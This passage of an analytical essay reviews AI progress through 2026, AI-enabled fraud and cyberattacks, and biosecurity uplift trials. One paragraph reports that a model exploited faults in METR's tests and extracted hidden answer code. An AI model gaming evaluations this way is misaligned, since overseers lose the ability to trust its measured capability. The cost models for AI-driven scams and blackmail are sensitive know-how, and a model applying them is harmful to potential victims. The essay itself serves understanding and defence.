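Carlini's criteria for a plateau were stricter. He would expect more models like GPT-4.5, which had cost OpenAI far more than GPT-4 but was only slightly better. He would also expect further training to improve such models little, and investors to lose patience.

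OpenAI published the data needed to check the first of these on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reported how well the company's models had predicted unseen text at the end of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The measure is called pretraining loss or log-perplexity, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute it. Give the model the words "I really like", look up the probability that it assigned to the actual next word, "chocolate", and take the negative logarithm. Then average over the whole text:

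L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) relays OpenAI's figures, which are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability the model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. The increases look small given how much the models differ in what they can do. Nobody had worked out beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

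The plateau that Carlini suspected in 2025 was real, at least for pretraining at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The models still became more capable and much more useful in those years, because reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning made up for the stall in pretraining.

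Then pretraining loss began to fall again. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) puts the decline at about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one, so when models reach that range depends largely on which rate applies in 2027.

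There are several reasons not to extend the steeper line very far:

- It rests on less than a year of models from one company. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem in about March 2026, and then used the ideas and computing power that had piled up. A backlog can only be cleared once.
- The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits to having used a small amount of test text.
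- Broader measures of capability show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note which suggests that models differ in how well they use a longer answer to improve their results. METR offers this as a hypothesis.

Anthropic has since published its own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. The data refute the 2025 view that pretraining had stopped yielding gains, but they can't show how long the current rapid progress will last.

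The financial evidence is harder to interpret. Carlini expected funding rounds of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars whether or not the models kept improving, so large rounds are weak evidence either way. Revenue is more informative, since the Moon landings never had any. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, May 2026) found that the leading companies' revenue seemed to be growing faster, mostly because of Anthropic. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. AI companies have paying customers, which weakens the comparison with NASA, but if training costs keep multiplying, they will need far more money than those customers now provide.

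### Models that help to build models

In the most dramatic version of Carlini's first future, a technology helps to build its successor. Computer chips are the standard example. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, and nobody in the 1970s could have gone straight to designing the chips of the 2020s. If models could help AI research in the same way, progress might continue even after spending levelled off.

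Researchers have begun to measure how much newer models speed up AI research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The random assignment makes this better evidence than asking researchers how productive they feel. But the study was a pilot with a single task, and success on that task could be measured by timing the script.

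Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. METR's *Notes* (2026) summarise Thomas Kwa's estimate that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone were making individual researchers there more than twice as productive.

Speeding up one part of a researcher's work speeds up the whole by less. Suppose a researcher spends half the working week on programming, and an agent makes the programming three times as fast. The same work now takes two thirds of a week, so the overall speed-up is only 1.5 times. Even an agent that programmed instantly could at most double the researcher's output until it also took over some of the other half, such as choosing experiments and waiting for them to finish. Todd concluded in May that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

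Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capability index. The best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The timing of this acceleration fits the arrival of reinforcement learning much better than it fits models improving themselves, because coding agents were not good enough in 2024 to explain it.

Anthropic's models began improving faster towards the end of 2025, later than OpenAI's, and some people have credited coding agents. A pseudonymous writer disagrees in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). The rate of improvement seems to have roughly doubled once at each company, with more than a year between the two speed-ups. If agents had caused the second, we might expect progress at the industry's leading edge to have accelerated twice, but it didn't. The simpler explanation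 is that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

AI increasingly helps people do AI research, but there isn't yet good public evidence of a loop that would keep accelerating without human help. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If that happened, it would be evidence of such a loop.

### What a test score measures

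Carlini's November 2025 essay relied on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing models. The first, CyberGym, comes from Dawn Song's group at Berkeley and contains about a thousand programs with known vulnerabilities for the model to find. The best model found about 13% of them when the group wrote its paper. Carlini reports that later in the year Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 66% with thirty tries at each.

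Thirty tries would be absurd in a school exam. They are fair here because anyone can tell at once whether an attack has worked. If a model succeeds on a given try with probability p, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in n tries is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with only a 3.5% chance of success on each try would have about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in thirty independent tries. An attacker can discard the failures and lose only computing time. A patient given thirty diagnoses, one of them correct, would be no better off, because somebody would still have to work out which one was right. The extra tries account for part of the rise from 13% to 66%, so that rise exaggerates how much the models themselves improved.

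The other benchmark was GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are meant to be hard to answer with a web search. People without the relevant expertise got about 28% right. The best models' scores rose from 55% to 92% in about a year.

Both results are now dated, and scores on newer, harder tests are also at or near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzles that o3 had solved at such expense. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a test can measure little further improvement.

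High scores raise the question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people think it measures. Carlini thinks GPQA lacks it. People cite GPQA as proof that models have reached "graduate level", but it covers three sciences, only in English, and uses questions designed to test humans. A student who answers a hard chemistry question has probably learned a lot of other chemistry too, but we can't assume that about a model. Carlini still thinks improvement on such a test over time is a rough sign of progress, which seems right as long as no one reads too much into the final score.

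METR tries to avoid some of these problems by measuring the length of tasks. Its researchers time skilled people on each task, mostly in software, and then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they call the model's 50% time horizon. It was 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from about five hours to forty takes three doublings, so the two figures are consistent, although METR added longer tasks to its set in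 between. METR originally estimated one doubling every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon grows about threefold each year at the old rate and about tenfold at the new one.

A model with a horizon of one week fails half of the tasks of that length, and tasks with an automatic check are tidier than most jobs, so it can't necessarily replace an employee for a week. Models can also cheat on the tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the test more often than any other public model that METR had tried with the same tools. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated these attempts.

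Models do less well on tests that resemble ordinary work. METR found that when recent agents' bug fixes passed a well-known benchmark's automatic checks, software maintainers would still have rejected about half of them. Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on its own index. Scores on that index are averages over quite different skills. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 at programming.

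One explanation covers most of these results. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, because developers can then reward the model millions of times without needing a person to judge its answers. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three. The exception was a test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, a setting that developers had not concentrated on. If this explanation is correct, we should expect models to be strongest at mathematics, programming and finding security flaws, and weaker wherever success is a matter of judgement. The need for checkable answers may be the limit that Carlini couldn't name. It would do little to prevent models from getting better at attacking software, because it is very easy to check whether an exploit works.

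### LeCun, Newport and the normal-technology view

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. Part of his argument is mathematical. If each token has a small probability e of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from, then an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

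P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model got one token in a thousand wrong and could never correct a mistake, an answer of 5,000 tokens would be right less than 1% of the time. The results of 2026 count heavily against this as a practical limit. Agents complete software tasks that run far longer than 5,000 tokens, because they can test their work, notice a mistake and go back to fix it.

LeCun's other objection is that text alone doesn't teach a model how the physical world behaves, which a cat or a small child learns by living in it. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes instead building systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions. Scores on proofs and programming are little evidence of whether a model understands the physical world. He could also fairly point out that today's best models have had a great deal of reinforcement learning and no longer depend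 on next-word prediction alone. But that would mean developers had found a way around the limit he saw in next-word prediction, which would do little to reassure anyone worried about what the models can do.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can't build superintelligent AI. He says that nobody knows whether it is possible, and that it would in any case take many key innovations beyond larger language models. He dismisses the idea that models will invent those innovations themselves as something futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. One of his readers objected that the best models had scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3 early in the year and had solved it completely by September.

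That reply shows rapid progress, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to build a superintelligence, so it doesn't refute Newport's main claim. His dismissal of self-improvement is weaker now, because the sixty-year-old idea has become testable, and METR's experiment is a small test of its first step. "Many innovations away" also gives no timeframe, and those innovations would come sooner if models helped with the research.

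Another of Newport's readers tried to prove that superintelligence is impossible using Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The reader concluded that a machine working from fixed axioms would sometimes need human help. This argument comes closest to identifying a law of nature that prevents superintelligence, but it rules out only a machine that is never wrong and can settle every question. A machine can outperform people without meeting that standard, as the chess program Stockfish does when it beats every human player without playing perfectly.

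More importantly, the first premise doesn't involve superintelligence. Newport himself expects "more cyber mayhem" if the companies carry on as they are. Even if he is right about everything in his essay, models could still become capable enough to help cause a catastrophe.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have the most developed sceptical position. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do so. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rebuilt them to suit the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products, and adoption, which is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change the outside world. A model capable of running a hospital has no power over one until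 somebody puts it in charge, and people can choose not to.

This thesis allows for better test scores, so they don't refute it. The finding that maintainers would reject half of the agents' bug fixes is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, and so is Epoch's disappointment with its six models. But the 2026 results are relevant to their narrower claim that there are few real intellectual tasks at which AI could far outperform people, as it has in chess. Mathematical proof now looks like one of those tasks, and finding software flaws may be another.

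The argument that adoption will be slow is most convincing for the economy as a whole, where the pace depends on the average firm. It is less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal can start using a technology on the day of its release, even if hospitals and banks may take twenty years to adopt it.

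## Cheaper attacks at larger scale

Criminals adopt a new technology when it is profitable, and a model can be profitable without doing the job better than a person. In March 2025, Carlini asked what would happen if models only did what ordinary scammers already do, but for far less money. This argument assumes much less about the technology than most warnings about AI do, and it would hold even if progress had stopped soon afterwards.

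Fraud is the simplest case. A fake email from the target's boss costs almost nothing to send, and nearly all the expense is the research that makes it convincing. Let p be the chance that the target pays, G the amount the swindler gains, and c the cost of preparing the attack on that one target. The attack is worth making if

p × G > c

The figures in this table are invented, and only the comparison between the columns matters.

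| | Human swindler | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per target (c) | $200, for a day's research | $0.50, for computing |
| Chance of success (p) | 2% | 1% |
| Gain from a success (G) | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Average gain per target (p × G) | $60 | $30 |
| Average result per target | Loss of $140 | Profit of $29.50 |
| Smallest gain worth pursuing (c ÷ p) | $10,000 | $50 |

The model in this example is half as convincing as the human, but the swindler still profits from using it because it costs 400 times less. Someone with $3,000 in the bank used to be fairly safe from tailored fraud because they weren't worth a day's work. Warning the public would help less than one might hope, because the model's chance of success would have to fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 6,000 before the swindler stopped making a profit.

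The table leaves out the cost of moving the stolen money, which often means paying people to pass it through their own bank accounts. If that costs $500 for each successful fraud, the smallest gain worth pursuing with a model rises from $50 to $550. Models do little to reduce this cost. Once the research is nearly free, banks and police may therefore do more good by making stolen money hard to move than by teaching people to spot suspicious emails.

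Carlini also suggests that criminals could train a model on the messages that worked, much as developers train chatbots on the answers people prefer. This would probably be slow at first, because a fraud that succeeds once in a hundred attempts gives the model little to learn from. But a gang that ran millions of attempts would have plenty of data.

### Blackmail and browser extensions

The same reasoning applies to breaking into computers. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, distinguish attacks with depth, which take a lot of work against one valuable target such as a bank, from attacks with breadth, which do the same simple thing to millions of people. Attackers have almost never managed both at once. The researchers explain this with a simple equation:

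value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Flaws in software with fewer users aren't proportionally cheaper to find and exploit, so attackers concentrate on popular software. They also need a way to make money that works on every victim. They usually choose ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment for unlocking them, because nearly everybody wants their data back.

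A model could change both habits. It could read the files instead of locking them, and look for whatever that particular person would pay most to keep quiet. The researchers tested this on half a million emails, long public, from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Conventional software for finding sensitive data picked out slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found more than 600, with over 95% correct. The model cost roughly $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional software.

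Finding a password mostly requires searching. For a harder test, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all of one employee's emails at a time and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. One man flirted with a colleague by email while discussing groceries with his wife, and the model concluded that he and the colleague were having an affair. No other model they tried could do this reliably. Processing the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

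The researchers then looked for flaws in software that attackers usually ignore. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It flagged 54 possible vulnerabilities. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 19 were real, three of them severe. The model's work cost $270, or $90 for each severe flaw, not counting the researchers' time. That was probably too expensive to be worthwhile for a criminal, because even companies with millions of users paid an average of only $501 for reports of such flaws, and a flaw in an extension with a few hundred users would be worth far less.

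In another experiment, a model that already had some access to a customer's browser navigated a bank's website and ordered a $500 transfer, using about $3 of computing. A real thief would have failed because this bank takes the fairly ordinary precaution of asking customers for a second confirmation before they pay somebody new.

Carlini and colleagues concluded that their attacks were likely still too expensive "for now". The price of a given level of model performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold in three years, depending on the estimate. If that continued, the $270 search would cost $30 three years later at the slower rate and 30 cents at the faster one. This forecast is safer than most in the field because it requires only that prices keep falling, not that models gain new abilities.

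Some of it came true quickly. In November 2025 Carlini reported that recent malware had begun to search victims' files for blackmail material. That month Adamski, Joyce and Ames (2025), in *The dawn of AI-orchestrated cyberattacks*, described a spying campaign, uncovered by Anthropic, in which a group backed by the Chinese state used AI to carry out nearly every stage autonomously. The monetisation paper had predicted that models would be of little use to states because they already have all the resources they need, but apparently states also value saving labour.

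Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. The figure covers only accounts that one company caught, so it doesn't show how common such use is. The security company Sophos (2026) warns that AI assistance often doesn't show up in the data that defenders collect, and that the true amount is likely higher than any vendor can prove.

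### Claude Mythos Preview

The argument so far holds even if attackers are mediocre. A stronger claim is that models now find flaws that experts have missed in the world's most closely studied software. In May 2025, Carlini and his co-authors wrote that models were not yet good at this. In November, he expected them to learn it soon, and they did within a few months.

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) tested agents built on two models that were already public, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave them a zero-day vulnerability in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code, and asked them to write exploits under various restrictions. The agents produced more than 40 exploits, and GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of his scenarios.

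Carlini's examples in his conference talk that spring included Ghost, a publishing platform with no critical vulnerability in its history. In 90 minutes, Claude found a flaw that let a stranger take control of a site's administrator database. The method needed little skill. A short script prompted the model about one file after another, and a second pass checked its findings.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, and let anyone crash a machine over the network. Another had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, which handles video for much of the internet. Automated tests had run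 the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. The researchers did not think an attacker could easily do much with the FFmpeg flaw.

The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but no one could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of the whole search is more informative. Even $20,000 is cheap for this sort of work. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to find a way into a system overnight, and had a complete working exploit by morning.

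The biggest change was in writing exploits. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Opus 4.6's low success rate doesn't contradict Heelan's results, because Firefox is a much larger and better-defended target than QuickJS. The Firefox test left out the sandbox, which normally confines whatever a web page runs, so these exploits alone would not have taken over anybody's computer.

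Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it went to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The company promised them up to $100 million in free use. It wanted to give defenders a head start before other developers built something similar. In October Anthropic expanded the arrangement to three levels of access, which security professionals can apply for.

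Outsiders had trouble checking the claims in April, because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and describing the rest would have helped attackers. For some of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a document. When the company later releases a document, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it existed in April and hasn't changed since, but not that it contains anything worthwhile. Contractors working for Anthropic also reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Linux and curl maintainers, who were not working for Anthropic, noticed bug reports suddenly improving that spring.

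The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the model a success rate of 73% on expert-level exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, but it failed to complete a second simulation. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, relays the May results for a newer version, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3.

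These networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Tom Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, concluded that it was still unclear whether Mythos was the fundamental threat that Anthropic described. Rhidian Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, urged companies to look past the marketing to the operational burden such a model brings. Goldstein, by contrast, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, called Mythos potentially the most destructive cyberweapon in history.

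Goldstein goes well beyond the evidence, since finding a flaw is only one part of a destructive attack. But the sceptics' point about undefended networks applies less widely than it may seem to, because many real organisations, such as small hospitals and town councils, have nobody watching their networks at night. The institute's simulation may be fairly realistic for them.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

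In July 2026 a developer released ARTEX, a free tool that lets a language model carry out a penetration test more or less by itself. Criminals were misusing it within weeks, and by autumn various attackers were using it. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints an alert in which the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) reported that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. One campaign stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The FBI thought the tool let people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once.

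The developer took ARTEX down in October, but this had little effect because others had copied it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the takedown. Some of the panels belonged to legitimate researchers.

On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled cyberattack campaigns that had targeted governments, police and other critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the federal cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI's notice calls the campaigns "SI-enabled", short for "super intelligence", but only because a presidential order tells agencies to use that term for AI. The bureau didn't name victims or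 give a number of incidents, but it said that people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had earlier forecast that AI would lead to more intrusions with more impact in the years to 2027. It expected the increase to come from improvements to existing methods, not from new kinds of threat, as quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. So far the forecast looks about right. ARTEX automates the usual stages of a break-in, from scouting a network to taking the data, and ThreatRoundup says such tools add "speed and scale".

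The NCSC also thought that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. This part of its forecast has held up less well: humans are still in charge, but the FBI says many of them no longer need much skill. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the bureau's description of the change in its headline.

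The autumn's events therefore support Carlini's argument about cost much better than the fear of a superhuman hacker. A skilled human team could have gone through the same stages, only more slowly and against fewer targets at once. Attackers may also be using zero-days that models have found, but in its warnings the FBI emphasises speed, scale and how little skill the tools require.

As models find more vulnerabilities, the statistics on them will need careful reading, because the share that attackers exploit can stay the same while the number they exploit rises. If the number recorded in a year doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 and the share stayed at 1%, attackers would be exploiting 1,000 flaws instead of 500.

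That wouldn't necessarily mean twice as many victims, because one flaw in a popular program can do more damage than a hundred in obscure ones. Most of the extra flaws would probably have been there already, so the increase wouldn't mean that software had become worse. Someone also has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use the same models, and they have the advantage of being able to search their source code before a program reaches customers. The researchers who tested Mythos Preview compare the models with fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of random input to find what breaks it. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run, after a "fraught" transition.

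Whether this is right depends partly on how many flaws there are and who looks first. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and its owner uses a model to find and fix 90 of them. An attacker who then runs the same model may find nothing, because that model has already missed the ten that remain. But an attacker with a better model could find some of those ten, and needs only one. The defender therefore needs a model about as good as the attacker's, and has to use it earlier and repair what it finds. This is the best argument for giving Mythos Preview to maintainers first. Goldstein expects rival companies to match such a model within months. If so, the head start is short.

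Repairing a flaw is the slow part, and even publishing the repair creates a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Users remain exposed until they install the update. This risk used to be tolerable because turning an update into an exploit was slow, specialised work. The ransomware WannaCry struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the fix for the flaw it used.

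Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how much of that time is left in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. They gave 21 Windows security updates, without the source code, to Mythos Preview, which built eight working exploits at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The model finished all eight before Microsoft's service for managing updates would typically have begun to deliver the fixes to company computers. That service needs about a week to offer an update to 90% of machines, and forces a restart only on the eleventh day. A company on this schedule has more than two weeks to spare if an exploit takes a month to build, but is exposed for ten days if it takes one day.

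All eight exploits gave full control of a computer to somebody who already had limited access to it, so an attacker would still have needed some other way to get that access. No other Claude model in the study built one for Windows. But an attacker doesn't need many exploits, and the better public models each built one or two for Firefox with their safeguards switched off.

The obvious response is to deliver updates faster. Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from roughly monthly to roughly weekly. Microsoft releases most fixes monthly but the most critical ones sooner, and some of its updates install without a restart. But faster delivery doesn't help until somebody has written the fix. To avoid swamping maintainers, Anthropic had people check the most serious reports from Mythos Preview before passing them on. The time this took helps explain why maintainers had fixed so few of the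 flaws by April.

It would be better to have fewer flaws in the first place. Many of the worst come from languages such as C, in which a small mistake can let a program write to memory it shouldn't touch. Memory-safe languages such as Rust automatically rule out most of these mistakes. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving critical components to them, which should take much less work now that models can program. Some flaws can still get through, because even these languages let programmers switch off the protection where code has to deal directly with hardware. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in such code, though it could not turn the flaw into a working exploit.

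Formal verification goes further, because a correct proof rules out whole families of flaws, including ones that no attacker has thought of yet. Engineers state mathematically what a program must do and then prove that the code does it, with a computer checking every step. Few companies have used the method, because writing the proofs takes specialists a very long time. Proof is now one of the things that models do best, so this may change. But a proof covers only the requirements that the engineers stated. If they forget to require that a stranger can't reset the administrator's password, a verified program may allow it.

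None of this helps much with equipment already in use. Power plants, medical devices and factory controllers often run for years on old software, and their owners may be unable to stop them for an update or afraid of what an update would break. The transition could last as long as these machines do. In the meantime, ordinary precautions can still make attacks less worthwhile. The FBI now recommends that organisations isolate a compromised system automatically and have a person approve payments, much like the second confirmation that stopped the model on the bank's website.

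The longest delay may be in software that nobody maintains. When Carlini and colleagues found their 19 flaws in small browser extensions, they wrote to the developers at their listed addresses. One developer replied and fixed the problem, and the others never answered.

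## Dangerous knowledge and the limits of refusals

A software company can usually repair a flaw after the first attacks, but a new disease keeps spreading during the months scientists need to develop and test a vaccine. Knowledge of how to make biological weapons has therefore become the standard example of what a model perhaps shouldn't pass on, even though nearly everyone who asks about biology has a good reason.

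As Carlini argues, a model could give people a specialist's ability to make a dangerous virus without the training that discourages its use. A rough calculation shows why that matters:

expected attackers = people with the ability × share of them who would use it

Suppose that 100,000 people have the ability to carry out an attack and one in a million of them would use it. The expected number of attackers is 0.1, so there would probably be none. If a model gave the same ability to 100 million people who were no more malicious, the expected number would rise to 100. These figures are invented, and 100 is far too high as a forecast because an attacker also needs money, materials, patience and luck, but wider access can still increase the danger a thousandfold without anyone becoming more malicious.

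A model could also replace accomplices, any of whom might go to the police. If each has a 20% chance of doing so, cutting the number of accomplices from five to one raises the chance that the plot stays secret from about 33% to 80%.

Scientific training does not always keep people from carrying out biological attacks. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Society's protection therefore depends heavily on how few people are able to carry out such an attack, and a good enough model would increase that number.

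### Hammers, debuggers and uranium

Many programmers would object that software is only a tool, like a hammer. Carlini points out that enriched uranium is a tool too. His example shows that some tools should be restricted, but not whether a language model is more like a hammer or enriched uranium.

A tool seems to call for restriction, as enriched uranium does, when it could lead to a catastrophe and also supplies much of the ability that an attacker lacks. The most obvious difference between uranium and a hammer is the worst harm that one person could do with each, but that test alone isn't enough, because a biology textbook might also contribute to a catastrophe and hardly anyone wants to restrict textbooks. A textbook leaves its reader with most of the work, and a debugger is useful mainly to people who already understand programs.

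It also matters how much legitimate use a restriction would prevent. Few people have any use for enriched uranium at home, but many use language models for ordinary work, which is a reason to restrict only particular uses of a model. Models are also harder to control than uranium, which is scarce and hard to process, because anyone who has a copy of a model can make another. Being harder to control does not make them less dangerous.

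Carlini has written that he might support letting anyone download capable models as long as the models couldn't easily help somebody produce something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. He wrote this condition down to hold himself to it. Researchers can partly test whether a model meets such a condition by measuring its uplift, the extra ability that people gain from it compared with ordinary sources such as web search.

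### From written plans to laboratory work

The research institute RAND published the best-known early study in January 2024. Fifteen groups of three people played attackers and drew up plans in four scenarios (Walsh, 2024). All the groups could use the internet, and in each scenario one group also had a chatbot and another had a different one. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference to the quality of the plans. But only four groups used each chatbot, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it tested models that are now several generations old.

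Anthropic ran its own planning trial in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial at any of the six other developers it compared. Zhang, Knight and colleagues report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection.

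Zhang and colleagues also tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems that required only a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also outperformed experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. That comparison may favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, which suggests that the participants weren't using them as effectively as they could have.

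Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of what novices can do in a laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in summer 2025 with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous topics.

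For eight weeks the participants spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory and received safety training but no scientific instruction. They worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used a model.

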